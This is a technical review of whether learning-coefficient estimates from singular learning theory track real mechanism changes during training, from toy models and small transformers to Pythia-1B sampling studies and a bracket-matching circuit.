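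This is good evidence for correspondence, because mathematicians had described the configurations independently and there was a theoretical reason to expect the coefficient to rise. But the loss curve already showed the transitions, so nobody needed the estimates to find them, and gradient descent never made the transition from pentagon to hexagon, whose timing the theory had predicted. Chen and colleagues concluded that a Bayesian transition need not have a counterpart in training, but proposed that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart. Their analysis supported this for all the observed transitions except two, where it was inconclusive.

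A 2026 rerun of the toy model gave less orderly results. Of 20 networks that differed only in random seed, only about a quarter followed the textbook course, in which a plateau ends with a jump in the effective rank of W from about 1.81 to 2. Effective rank is roughly the number of dimensions that the arrows use. About one network in five got stuck at a worse solution. In the runs with a clean jump, the learning-coefficient estimate was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points of the same run. It was not similarly elevated earlier, around step 700, when the individual features first emerged.

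The rerun also varied the sparsity, the share of the time that an input is zero. The network develops superposition at the usual sparsity of 0.7, but at 0.3 it keeps only two features, one for each dimension, and the transition does not occur. The estimate drifted about three times as much at 0.3 as at 0.7, though it should have been fairly steady at 0.3 if its changes tracked the transition.

This is the clearest false alarm among the small-network tests, although a network at a sparsity of 0.3 does still learn its two features. The false alarm may also come from how the coefficient is estimated. Inputs are active more than twice as often at 0.3 as at 0.7, which probably makes the loss steeper. With fixed sampler settings, a steeper loss raises the estimate even if the coefficient stays the same. Someone with only the curve still could not tell this kind of drift from the formation of a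 circuit.

### Attempts to predict the timing

If free energy governs transitions, it might also determine how long they take. Lakkapragada modelled this relationship on the Arrhenius law of chemistry, in which the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy. The logarithm of the delay before a transition should then vary linearly with the change in free energy, which Lakkapragada calculated from the loss and the estimated learning coefficient before and after the transition. The fit was weak for modular addition, and the result for the toy model of superposition was inconclusive.

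Each addition network trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible sums. For the networks that grokked, the fitted line sloped downwards. Lakkapragada counted this as support, although the printed formula implies an upward slope. In the 60 toy-model runs, a stretch of training counted as a transition if at least a tenth of the total fall in the loss happened during it. The fitted line sloped upwards when Lakkapragada smoothed the loss curve first, but downwards with a simpler rule and no smoothing.

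The weak fit is not surprising, because reaction rates in chemistry depend on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference in energy between them. Lakkapragada leaves estimating such barriers to future work. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the coefficient changes when a mechanism forms. The 332 of 500 addition networks that never grokked could have served as a useful control, but Lakkapragada estimated the coefficient only for those that did, so these runs don't show whether the estimate also changes in a network that keeps memorizing.

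### Five stages in a small language model

The 3-million-parameter transformer whose training Hoogland and colleagues divided into five stages is much closer to a real language model. It was trained on ordinary text, although it has only two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. Earlier researchers had shown that transformers of this design form induction circuits, so the team knew which circuit to expect, but not when it would form or how the curve would change at that point.

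| Stage | Training steps | Estimate | Change found in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | rises | learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | rises | uses position, learns common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | falls | previous-token heads develop |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | rises | induction heads develop |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | nearly level | none identified |

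For LM1, the team compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of pairs of adjacent tokens (bigrams) in the training data. The predictions came closest to these frequencies around the first boundary, when their score was within 0.3 nats (about 0.43 bits) of the best possible. After that, the model used more than the current token to make its predictions.

The team set LM2's positional embeddings to zero, removing the learned numbers that indicate each token's position in the text. This made almost no difference before the first boundary but raised the loss after it. During the same stage, the model improved sharply on a list of common three- and four-token sequences relative to other text of the same length.

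The checks for LM3 and LM4 used sequences of random tokens, in which only the induction pattern could help the model. Two heads in the first layer attended increasingly to the previous token. During LM4, two heads in the second layer began to attend to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Together these heads make up the induction circuit. The model's loss late in a text also fell relative to its loss near the beginning, as expected if it had started to use repeated patterns.

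The stages do match the formation of the induction circuit, but only loosely. The attention of the previous-token heads rose throughout LM3 and LM4, and some first-layer heads had already begun to change in LM2. The heads that would later form the circuit also began to read from one another's outputs in LM2, before there was any measurable effect on the model's predictions. The circuit therefore formed over three stages, and the learning-coefficient estimate fell during one of them. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may explain the fall, but they did not establish this.

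The match is also weaker evidence because the team drew the boundaries before looking for changes. The only intervention among the checks in that study was removing the positional embeddings; the other checks relied on the model's predictions and attention patterns. The team did not claim to have found every important change, and they acknowledged that some changes may be too small to affect the curve.

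The team repeated the training with five random seeds, and the first four stages appeared in every run. In three of the five runs, the procedure split the last stage, LM5, into further stages, but the team drew no conclusions from this because the estimates are noisy so late in training. LM5 covers about two thirds of the training run, and its main change is still unknown.

A one-layer transformer also came closest to the bigram frequencies at step 900, as the two-layer model did. This was the second boundary in the one-layer model but the first in the two-layer model. The learning-coefficient estimate had risen before this point in the two-layer model, whereas in the one-layer model it had been falling since step 400. The team did not closely investigate the cause of this difference.

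The position of a boundary can also depend on the sampler's settings. Wang and colleagues later estimated the coefficient of the two-layer model on many other kinds of text, from mathematical abstracts to children's stories. Most of the curves had nearly the same shape as the original, but on some datasets the fall in LM3 ran from step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of from 6,500 to 8,500. They attributed the shift mainly to a small change in the inverse temperature, which had raised nβ from 23 to 30. The start of a 2,000-step stage can therefore move by 1,000 steps without any change in the network, so a close match in timing deserves little weight.

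### Regression in context and the fall in LR4

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on linear regression. Each training sequence is a short list of examples, each pairing four numbers with an output. The output is a weighted sum of the four numbers plus noise. The weights are hidden and differ from list to list, so the network has to infer them from the earlier examples in the same list. Statisticians know the best possible predictions for this task, which provide a standard for judging the network's behaviour but not its internal mechanism.

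Five stages appeared here too, and they varied very little across five random seeds. In LR1 the network learned to predict zero, the best guess when ignoring the earlier examples, and in LR2 it learned to use those examples. The loss curve clearly shows where both stages end. The next two stages are harder to see in the loss. During LR4, from step 126,000 to step 320,000, the loss fell by only 0.05 while the learning-coefficient estimate fell by 44.1. Repeated sampling with different seeds changed the estimates by only about 4 on average, so sampling noise cannot explain the fall.

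The team found two changes during LR3 and LR4. The network's predictions got worse for inputs much larger than those typical of training, though they kept improving for ordinary inputs. Many of the weights in its layer normalization, the operation that rescales signals between parts of a transformer, also shrank towards zero. The shrinkage began in the last layer normalization and spread to earlier ones during LR4. Training included no penalty on large weights, so something in the architecture or in gradient descent must have caused the shrinkage.

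Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this collapse explains part of the fall. This is plausible because if a normalization weight is exactly zero, the signal it multiplies disappears, and later parameters that act on that signal no longer affect the output. A fall of 44 corresponds to the loss of about 88 fully constrained parameters. But the argument requires weights that are exactly zero, and the trained weights are only small. At a finite temperature, the estimate also falls when the loss's curvature in some direction becomes too small for the sampler to detect, even if the exact coefficient does not change. LR4 may therefore be a change in the coefficient or only in its estimate.

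In either case, the network came to depend on fewer of its parameters while doing nearly the same job. The curve showed this change, although the loss barely changed. The change was not the formation of a circuit, and an engineer who took the curve's movement for a new capability would have been wrong. The most noticeable effect on behaviour was a loss of robustness. The fifth stage, LR5, has no known counterpart in the network.

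Falling coefficient estimates also fit the Bayesian account poorly. At equal loss, a lower coefficient means a lower free energy, so an ideal Bayesian learner would favour the solution at the end of LR4 and would not have concentrated on the earlier, more constrained one. Hoogland and colleagues regard a full theoretical account of these stages as an open problem.

The team also computed two other geometric measures for the same run, the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). These showed only one of the four stage boundaries. For this network at least, the result counts against the objection that any measure would have shown the same changes.

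### From ridge regression to memorization

The movement is in the other direction when the hidden weights come from a fixed list instead of being new each time. Carroll and colleagues studied this case in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). If the list has an intermediate length, the transformer first behaves like ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any set of weights. Later it specializes in the sets on the list, in effect memorizing them. Both solutions have exact formulas, so the team could compare the network's predictions with each one without using the learning coefficient.

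Carroll and colleagues explained the shift by the trade-off between loss and the learning coefficient in the free energy formula. The memorizing solution has a lower loss but a higher coefficient, and their estimates supported this explanation. Because the direction of the change follows from theory, the result is stronger evidence than a change found by searching through a training stage afterward. But the comparison only identifies the function the network computes, and two networks with different circuits could compute the same function.

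### Attention heads and a circuit nobody had described

Wang and colleagues used refined coefficients to study the language model one head at a time. They first classified its 16 heads without using the coefficients. For each head, they replaced the output with its average over the data, collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss increased most, and sorted these tokens by the pattern that would have let the model predict them. Two heads were previous-token heads, one attended to the current token, and two were induction heads. The remaining eleven were multigram heads, which store common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps between them.

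The weight-refined curves of the heads were similar at the start of training and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm given only the curves grouped the heads by type. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more multigrams tended to have higher final estimates, while those with simple rules, such as induction or bracket matching, had lower ones. This agreement between the estimates and the heads' functions was not guaranteed, because the coefficient is defined without reference to what a head does. Ablation scores plotted over training also separated several types of head, and the Hessian trace partly did.

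Wang and colleagues predicted that induction heads would have higher estimates on code than on general text, because code contains many repeated names and phrases. They also predicted lower estimates on code for heads whose multigrams are rare there. Both predictions were correct. The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7 (layers and heads are both numbered from zero), had nearly identical estimates on general text, but 1:6 had a much higher estimate on code. The team inferred that 1:6 specialized in patterns common in code and checked this by ablation. The model's predictions that suffered most without 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters than those that suffered without 1:7. The team judged this by inspecting examples, so the check involves some judgement.

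The code curves also suggested that the two heads formed at different times, since the curve for 1:6 peaked several thousand steps after the curve for 1:7. The team tested this by removing one head and measuring how well the model learned from context with the other, and found the same delay. Here the refined curves described the induction circuit in more detail than the stages LM3 and LM4 had.

Wang and colleagues' most ambitious result concerns a structure they had not identified beforehand. A one-layer transformer can learn simple multigrams, but more complicated ones may require heads in different layers to work together. The two-layer model begins to behave differently from a one-layer model around LM3, so they suspected that heads would start working together then. They generated text with a trained one-layer model and estimated each head's coefficient on that text. Because the one-layer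 model has learned only simple patterns, the estimate should reflect how much each head depends on those patterns.

The estimates for the multigram heads in the first layer fell markedly from LM3 onwards. This was unexpected, since ablation had shown that these heads mainly predicted multigrams throughout training. The team proposed that the heads stopped predicting some simple multigrams and instead passed information to the second layer. Head 0:7 fitted this idea. At step 8,500 it helped to complete words such as "transformation", but by the end of training, removing it mostly damaged the prediction of closing brackets. Head 1:5, in the second layer, had specialized in the same task, and brackets and similar paired symbols accounted for 98% of the tokens most affected by its removal.

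Wang and colleagues then tested the connection with path patching, a form of ablation that disturbs the signal along only one route through the network. They disturbed only what head 1:5 received from the multigram heads in the first layer. For nested brackets, the disturbance began to raise the loss at about the time the curves had suggested. For brackets without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training. A separate calculation from the weights showed that, during LM4, the second-layer multigram heads began to read more strongly from those in the first layer. The team called the combined structure the multigram circuit.

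The curve led Wang and colleagues to particular heads, and they formed a hypothesis about them and then confirmed it with interventions. This is close to how one would want the method to work in a large model. But their hypothesis did not come from the curve alone. They already suspected cooperation between layers, knew roughly when to look for it and chose a dataset designed to reveal it. They also had a complete classification of the heads, which no one has for a frontier model. They report broadly consistent findings for other random seeds, though all in the same small architecture.

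The finding also qualifies the results for the whole model, because the whole-model curve can evidently stay flat while the model's parts reorganize considerably. Between step 8,500 and the end of training, some multigrams moved from one layer to the other. For instance, the prediction of "ago" in phrases such as "years ago" moved from head 0:0 to head 1:0. Much of this period falls within LM5, when the whole-model estimate was nearly level and the earlier search had found no significant change.

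### Matches, false alarms and unexplained stages

| Result | Case | Basis for comparison | Expected beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | transitions between polygons | exact configurations | yes, the direction |
| Match | ridge regression to memorization | exact formulas for both solutions | yes, the direction |
| Match | LM1 to LM4 | predictions, attention patterns, one ablation | circuit yes, timing no |
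| Match | types of attention head | ablation and attention patterns | no |
| Suggested by the estimates | multigram circuit | path patching, ablation, weights | cooperation yes, its place no |
| False alarm | drift at a sparsity of 0.3 | known absence of superposition | no |
| Partly explained | LR3 and LR4 | shrinking weights, weaker results on large inputs | no |
| Unexplained | LM5, LR5, early fall in the one-layer model | no matching change found | no |

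The matches outnumber the failures, but counting them overstates the evidence. The four stages of the language model and the results for its heads come from closely related studies of one architecture, and most of the teams included people who had helped develop the estimator. The failures are also harder to count, because a stage without a known counterpart may be a false alarm or may mark a real change that nobody has found. The multigram circuit shows that a search can miss such a change.

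None of these experiments gives the error rate an engineer would need to judge a new curve. Measuring one would take many training runs, including controls in which no circuit forms. One group would mark changes in the curves, while another would establish when each mechanism appeared without seeing the curves. The sparsity comparison and the addition networks that never grokked come closest to such controls, but the sparsity comparison produced a false alarm, and nobody has reported learning-coefficient estimates for the addition networks.

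## Estimates in billion-parameter models without a known answer

For language models with billions of parameters, researchers have no exact learning coefficient or full account of the mechanisms to compare with an estimate. They have instead judged the estimates by weaker standards, such as whether repeated runs agree and whether the estimates correlate with some other property of the model.

### Repeatable estimates

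In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had scaled estimation to models with billions of parameters. Sampling needs more memory than training, but the usual methods of spreading a model over many processors kept this manageable. As a rule of thumb, the group said, anyone who can train a model can also sample around it. The group had feared that larger models would need far more draws, but a few hundred, spread over a handful of chains, often gave consistent measurements.

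Settings were also hard to choose, because trying every combination takes too much compute in a large model. Timaeus borrowed a technique called preconditioning from the optimizer RMSProp. It scales each parameter's steps according to the size of its recent gradients, as the most accurate sampler in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark did. Timaeus found that preconditioning improved the results and made them less sensitive to the settings.

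Consistent measurements can still be wrong. Chains that start at the same checkpoint, use the same settings and stop after the same number of steps may agree even if none has reached the distribution it should sample. In a model with a billion parameters, such agreement is almost guaranteed, because the total length of a random walk averages over a billion coordinates and so hardly varies from one chain to the next. All the chains can therefore be wrong by about the same amount.

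Ji and colleagues computed estimates for single components of Pythia-1B in two ways, from all 160 updates of each chain and from only the last 60. The two methods ranked the components almost identically, with a median correlation of 0.994, but the estimates from the last 60 updates were typically 1.89 times as large. The loss was still climbing during those 60 updates, and in 90.5% of cases it was higher in the second half than in the first. The size of the estimates therefore depended on when the sampler stopped.

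The estimate also depends on the other settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the sampler on a single trained network. The estimate varied steadily with the logarithm of the localization strength, and the paper concludes that estimates are comparable only if the settings are the same. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues calculated the part of the estimate that comes from the Fisher information and found no setting at which it levelled off. It grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in the ratio of inverse temperature to localization strength, and faster at the highest ratios.

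### Compressibility as an outside check

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues looked for a standard that does not involve the sampler. If a network has a low learning coefficient, many nearby parameter settings work almost as well as the trained one, so it should be possible to store the parameters less precisely. They derived this connection mathematically, then tested it in the Pythia models.

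The mathematics concerns a sender transmitting n data points to a receiver. Both have the same network architecture, but only the sender has the trained parameters. The sender first transmits a parameter setting and then the data, encoded with the help of the network's predictions. Specifying the parameters more precisely makes the first part longer and the second part shorter. The best compromise is to let the loss rise by about 1/n per data point, because the total penalty over n points then stays bounded.

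Specifying a region of volume V(ε) takes a message of length log(1/V(ε)), up to a constant. By the volume law, this is about λ · log(1/ε), or λ · log n when ε = 1/n. Urdshals and colleagues proved that some code of this kind is longer than the best possible code by only the terms that the free energy formula adds to the loss, plus a bounded amount. The proof assumes that some parameter setting matches the data distribution exactly, that the data points are independent, and that no outcome has a probability below a fixed minimum.

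The step from this theorem to practical compression is less rigorous. Suppose an engineer rounds each of d parameters to a grid with spacing h. The original setting then lies in a cell of volume proportional to h^d. If this volume may not exceed V(ε), the number of bits needed per parameter is about

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

A cell with a small enough volume might still have the wrong shape to fit inside the region, so the formula is a heuristic.

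The team tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They used checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000, leaving out later ones because the original training runs seemed unstable. At each checkpoint they rounded every parameter to one of a small number of evenly spaced values, choosing the range of values that did the least damage. They then looked for the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 nats.

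They estimated the learning coefficient with a preconditioned sampler, using four chains of 200 steps, or 100 steps for models with at least a billion parameters. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 graphics processor. At that rate, a curve through all 154 public Pythia checkpoints would take about 540 processor-hours, which is little compared with the compute needed to train a large model.

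Checkpoints with higher estimates needed more values. Over much of training the relationship was nearly linear, with a straight line accounting for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98), though the fits left out some checkpoints. Other loss tolerances gave similar curves, but other ways of compressing or disturbing the models gave less tidy results.

| Change to the model | Relation to the estimate |
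|---|---|
| rounding, with the best range of values | nearly linear over much of training |
| rounding, with the range set by the largest parameter | increases together, poorer linear fit |
| replacing matrices with lower-rank ones | mostly increases together, levels off late in the 6.9-billion model |
| noise in proportion to each parameter | tolerance mostly falls as the estimate rises |
| noise of a fixed size | complicated |
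| removing attention heads, then retraining | too irregular to compare |

Urdshals and colleagues call the linear relationship an independent check that the estimates capture meaningful information about complexity. The check is weaker than an R² of 0.98 suggests, because both quantities mostly increase during training. In the models with 160 million parameters or more, the estimate rose smoothly with the training step, and the number of values needed followed a similar course. Any two quantities that rise steadily will lie close to a line when plotted against each other. A stricter test would be whether their short-term changes also match.

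The formula does not explain the line either. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per parameter. The estimates for these models were only in the hundreds, which for the largest model gives less than a millionth of a bit per parameter. A change of a few hundred in λ would therefore have no visible effect on rounding. Either the estimates are far too low but roughly proportional to the true coefficients, or the line has another cause. The formula also applies to very small tolerances, and 0.5 is large, since a rise of 0.5 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 39%.

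The team openly acknowledges the unrealistically low estimates, the gaps in the theory of SGLD and the poorly understood effect of temperature. The theoretically justified inverse temperature did not give stable estimates, so they used another and assumed that it would not distort comparisons between checkpoints of the same model.

Rounding and sampling both measure how much the loss rises when the parameters are disturbed, so their agreement suggests that the estimate reflects how much disturbance a model can tolerate. The result is still useful because the estimates did not simply follow the tolerance for noise of a fixed size. It partly supports the estimation link, but it does not test whether changes in the estimate mark changes in mechanism, because a compression test doesn't identify what any component computes.

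The curves are also hard to interpret because they are so smooth. From step 2,000 onwards, the whole-model curves of the larger models showed no clear stages comparable to those in the 3-million-parameter transformer, even though Pythia-1B was still improving at tasks such as matching brackets during the period the estimates cover. The one conspicuous feature was a very large estimate for the 14-million-parameter model at step 90,000, which the team attributed to a suspected training instability.

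### How far the sampler moves the weights

The learning coefficient describes the region immediately around a checkpoint, so the sampler's draws should stay close to it. Ji and colleagues tested this in Pythia-1B. They ran the sampler on five components and on the whole model at four checkpoints each, for 24 conditions with two chains per condition. They took their settings from the estimator's reference software, with a localization strength of 100 and an inverse temperature nβ of 636 or 1,700. The loss measured how well the model predicted closing brackets in artificial strings of nested brackets.

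They first defined a region in which the model's predictions stay nearly the same. Inside it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions is at most 0.02 nats, the loss changes by at most 0.1 nats, and accuracy changes by at most two percentage points. No group of weights may move by more than half its typical size.

After 160 updates, the weights had moved by 2.96 times their typical size with the smaller of two step sizes and by 6.88 times with the larger. None of the 48 chains ended inside the region at either step size. The limit on weight movement was only part of the reason, because even in the mildest case the median divergence was 1.56 nats, 78 times the divergence limit.

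Most of this movement was noise. Noise alone spreads a parameter by √(ηs) after s steps of size η. With η = 0.00001 and s = 160, this is 0.04, several times the size of a typical weight in the tested parts of the model. The displacement was the same at both inverse temperatures, so the loss had little influence on it.

The loss did have some influence, but at the smaller step size it pushed the estimate below zero in 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions, depending on the inverse temperature, with medians of −172 and −544. A learning coefficient cannot be negative. Pythia-1B had learned from general text and was not at a minimum of the bracket loss, so the sampler fine-tuned it on brackets. When the sampler ran on the whole model at the final checkpoint, the loss on closing brackets fell from 1.38 nats to 0.81. In theory, a checkpoint on a slope of the loss produces the same error. At the larger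 step size, sampling diverged in the whole model and the MLP blocks.

Keeping the weights within about 5% of their typical size requires a stronger pull towards the checkpoint, with a localization strength of about 700,000, or 7,000 times the reference value. At a strength of a million, all 48 chains stayed inside the region, but the loss had almost no effect on where they went. The draws effectively came from the localizing prior alone, which amounts to adding random noise to the checkpoint.

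The estimate then measures little more than the trace of the Fisher information, as the finite-temperature formula implies. Ji and colleagues concluded that tuning the chain cannot solve the problem, so in their main measurements they restricted the draws to the region directly.

### An upside-down loss curve

Ji and colleagues had also run a much larger sweep of 49,588 estimates, covering every component, every layer and the whole model at all 154 checkpoints. Its settings were looser than the reference ones. The inverse temperature nβ was only 1.77, and in each update the loss contributed about a hundred-thousandth as much as the noise. At the final checkpoint, sampling raised the whole model's loss on closing brackets from 1.38 nats to 10.56, barely below the 10.83 expected from random guessing among all 50,304 tokens.

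The estimate compares the average loss of the draws with the checkpoint's own loss, called the clean loss. If sampling wrecks the model at every checkpoint, the average loss is nearly the same each time and only the clean loss varies, so the learning-coefficient curve is the clean-loss curve turned upside down. In the sweep, the whole-model estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the clean loss, both for strings with two types of bracket and for strings with four.

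Such a curve would add very little to the ordinary loss curve, which takes far less compute to record. It would climb whenever the model improved at the task, and an engineer could easily mistake the climb for evidence of a new mechanism.

A constant average loss accounts for 86% of the variation in the estimate for two bracket types and 92% for four, but only 18% and 49% from step 2,000 onwards. Much of the close fit therefore comes from the steep improvement at the start of training.

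Clean loss also explains less about single components. Ji and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the network's internal signals, to measure how well the model represented the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket. Across training, the estimates for single components had a median correlation of 0.75 with the probe's accuracy, and 0.61 after adjusting for checkpoint order and clean loss. Adjusting for the size of the weights as well reduced the correlation to 0.46, and to 0.24 for the strings with two bracket types. Noise of a fixed size disturbs small weights more than large ones, so a curve can drift as the weights grow or shrink, even if the sampler's settings never change.

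Changes in the estimate from one checkpoint to the next had a correlation of only 0.05 with changes in the probe's accuracy. Reading a curve means interpreting its changes, and here they carried almost no information about when the model learned this variable. The difference between the correlations of 0.05 and 0.75 also shows how much a shared trend can add to a correlation, which is a reason for caution about the straight lines in the compressibility study.

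### Whether preconditioned samplers avoid the problem

The results from Pythia-1B cover a narrow case. Ji and colleagues used plain SGLD, ran it for only 160 updates in the tests with reference settings, and measured the loss on one artificial task that the model had not been specifically trained on. Urdshals and colleagues used a preconditioned sampler and drew their batches from the Pile, the Pythia models' training data. Their checkpoints were therefore probably much closer to a minimum of the loss being measured, leaving the sampler less room to fine-tune the model.

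The largest sampled model is a 9-billion-parameter reward model based on Google's Gemma 2. A reward model scores the responses of other language models. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) sampled it with a preconditioned sampler in *Patterning in Practice*. They used the draws to calculate susceptibilities rather than to estimate the learning coefficient. Susceptibilities measure how the expected loss on a benchmark would change if a particular training example counted for more.

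The work took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors, including the evaluation of about 74,500 training examples. When the team retrained the model with new weights for the examples, its bias towards long responses shrank, so the draws contained usable information about the training data. But the team sampled around only one checkpoint, so the study has no learning-coefficient curve. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the team reused the example weights from the 9-billion-parameter one and did no further sampling.

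These studies use very different settings. The last column of the table gives 1/√γ, the distance a typical parameter would spread from its starting value if localization were the only constraint and the chain ran long enough.

| Study | Model | Sampler | nβ | γ | Steps per chain | 1/√γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdshals and colleagues | Pythia, up to 6.9 billion | preconditioned | 30 | 300 | 100–200 | 0.058 |
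| Wang, Donoway and Murfet | Gemma 2 reward model, 9 billion | preconditioned | 300 | 50,000 | about 3,000 | 0.0045 |
| Ji and colleagues, large sweep | Pythia-1B | plain | 1.77 | 0.012–0.1 | 160–210 | 3.2–9.1 |
| Ji and colleagues, reference settings | Pythia-1B | plain | 636 or 1,700 | 100 | 160 | 0.1 |

Preconditioning changes how quickly each parameter moves but, in principle, not the sampler's target distribution, so it can prevent divergence without keeping the draws close to the checkpoint. Judging from the figures for Pythia-1B, a typical weight is roughly 0.013 to 0.024 in size. With a localization strength of 300, as in the compressibility study, the sampler could eventually move such a weight by two to four times its size wherever the loss does not constrain it, though chains of 100 steps may stop well before that. The setting for the Gemma model is much tighter and would allow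 a weight of this size to move by only a fifth to a third of its size.

These figures are calculated from the settings. Settling the question would require repeating the displacement test with a preconditioned sampler on ordinary text. Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark tested such samplers only on linear networks.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the volume around a checkpoint directly instead of using a Langevin chain. They move from the checkpoint in a random direction until the predictions have changed by a fixed amount, such as 0.01 nats, repeat this in several directions, and calculate the volume from the distances. This basic method underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude, because a few very flat directions contribute most of the volume and random choices almost always miss them.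 Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by favouring flatter directions, which they can identify from information that common optimizers already store.

This method very rarely overestimates the volume by much, so when two versions disagree, the larger result is usually the better one. It also measures changes relative to the checkpoint's own predictions, so the checkpoint doesn't have to be a minimum of the loss. For a Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the estimated chance that randomly drawn initial parameters would land in the region was about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

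Like learning-coefficient estimates, the negative logarithm of the volume increases as a language model trains. But the method gives the volume at one tolerance, not the rate at which the volume shrinks as the tolerance is reduced, so it can only serve as a cross-check. Scherlis and Belrose also write that SGLD estimators need many passes through the data to settle. This is hard to reconcile with Timaeus's few hundred draws, unless those draws were consistent without having settled.

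### The distance to frontier training

The largest language model with a learning-coefficient curve in these studies has 6.9 billion parameters. Timaeus planned to reach tens of billions during 2025 and possibly hundreds of billions. In the September talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) said that researchers had established the link between stages of training and internal structure in small language models and were now studying larger ones. The talk included no curve for a frontier model.

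The Pythia model has about 2,300 times as many parameters as the transformer with five known stages. A frontier model with 350 billion parameters would have about 50 times as many as the Pythia model, so the second increase is smaller than the first. But frontier models also differ from Pythia in how developers build and train them, and in who has access to the results.

Estimating a learning-coefficient curve requires checkpoints from throughout training. The Pythia checkpoints are public, so one team could estimate coefficients from them and another could examine the sampler on the same family of models. Frontier developers generally keep their intermediate checkpoints private, so their own staff could produce a curve, but outsiders could not check whether the settings were sound or whether the curve merely followed the loss.

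Many large models now use mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. None of the estimates above comes from such a model. The volume law assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the parameters, but in these models a tiny parameter change can send a token to a different expert and make the output jump. An expert that receives no tokens has no effect on the loss, so its parameters add nothing to the coefficient. If training began to send tokens to it, the coefficient could rise because of the new routing, even if the expert computed nothing new.

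Developers also change the mix of data during training, for example by adding more code or mathematics towards the end. If the sampler draws its batches from the current mix, the estimate can jump when the mix changes, even if the parameters haven't. Using the same texts for every estimate avoids this. But the model may then be far from a minimum of the loss on those texts, as Pythia-1B was on brackets, and the estimate could turn negative or reflect the slope of the loss.

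In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own attempts and learns from a reward, so there is no fixed set of texts. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adapts the estimator by replacing the loss with regret, the amount by which the expected reward falls short of the best attainable. It recommends using one fixed regret function to compare models trained with different settings. The best attainable reward need not be known, because it cancels when the estimator subtracts the checkpoint's regret from the average regret over the draws. For a large language model, however, each draw would require a new batch of generated responses, which takes much more computation than calculating the loss on existing text. Urdshals and colleagues say their framework does not yet explain the capabilities that models gain from fine-tuning and reinforcement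 learning.

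## A test against an independently identified circuit in Pythia-1B

Pythia is an open checkpoint suite, a family of language models whose developers have published many snapshots from training. Its models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Each has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one from every thousandth step up to 143,000.

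Suites like Pythia fall between toy networks and frontier models. Their models learned from hundreds of billions of tokens of real text, and nobody designed the mechanisms inside them. Anyone can load a checkpoint and intervene on it, so researchers can find a circuit without using the geometry of the loss landscape and then check whether learning-coefficient estimates from the same checkpoints agree with it. The resulting ground truth is less complete than in a toy network, because interventions in a billion-parameter model can confirm that certain components carry out a computation but cannot show that no others contribute.

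Ji and colleagues made the first such comparison in a pretrained language model. They identified a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B by intervention alone, measured the local geometry of all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints, and checked whether the two sets of results agreed.

### How interventions established the circuit

The task is to close brackets in the right order. After "( [ ]", for instance, the next closing bracket must be round, because the round bracket is still open. A standard algorithm solves this with a stack, which is a list of the brackets still open. It adds each opening bracket to the top, removes the top entry at each closing bracket, and chooses each closing bracket to match the top entry. The algorithm determines the stack's contents at every position, so the team had exact values to compare with the model's internal signals.

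Pythia-1B predicts closing brackets only moderately well. In strings with four types of bracket, its top prediction was correct at 59.5% of the positions where a closing bracket came next. Of its errors, 77% were opening brackets, which were usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

A variable can be readable from a network's activations without the network having learned it or using it. Before any training, a linear probe could already read the depth of nesting from an early layer of Pythia-1B, with an R² of 0.86. The team therefore relied on interventions. They set each component's output to zero in turn, then restored components one by one to an ablated model until it recovered 80% of its original preference for the correct closing bracket over an incorrect one. They assigned roles to 26 components based on their attention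 patterns and on tests of which later components used their output.

| Stage | Components (layers count from zero) | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the MLP block and all eight heads of layer 0 | encode the current bracket |
| 2 | five MLP blocks and three heads in layers 1–5 | update the stack |
| 3 | five heads in layers 7–14 | read which type of bracket needs closing |
| 4 | the MLP block of layer 11 | select the matching closing bracket |
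| 5 | the last three MLP blocks | adjust the final prediction |

The strongest evidence for the circuit comes from removing the stack variable. The team found 24 directions in the model's internal signals that represent the stack, covering six positions and four bracket types. They fitted these directions on one set of strings and tested them on 384 others. Removing them from the outputs of the eight stage 2 components cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

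The account is incomplete, because the model kept only 76% of its preference for the correct bracket when the team reduced the outputs of 24 components to the variables they had identified. Some components also lower accuracy, which rose by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points when the team removed the answer-related output of any one of the last three MLP blocks. The comparison with geometry therefore measures an ablation's effect by how far the predictions move in either direction.

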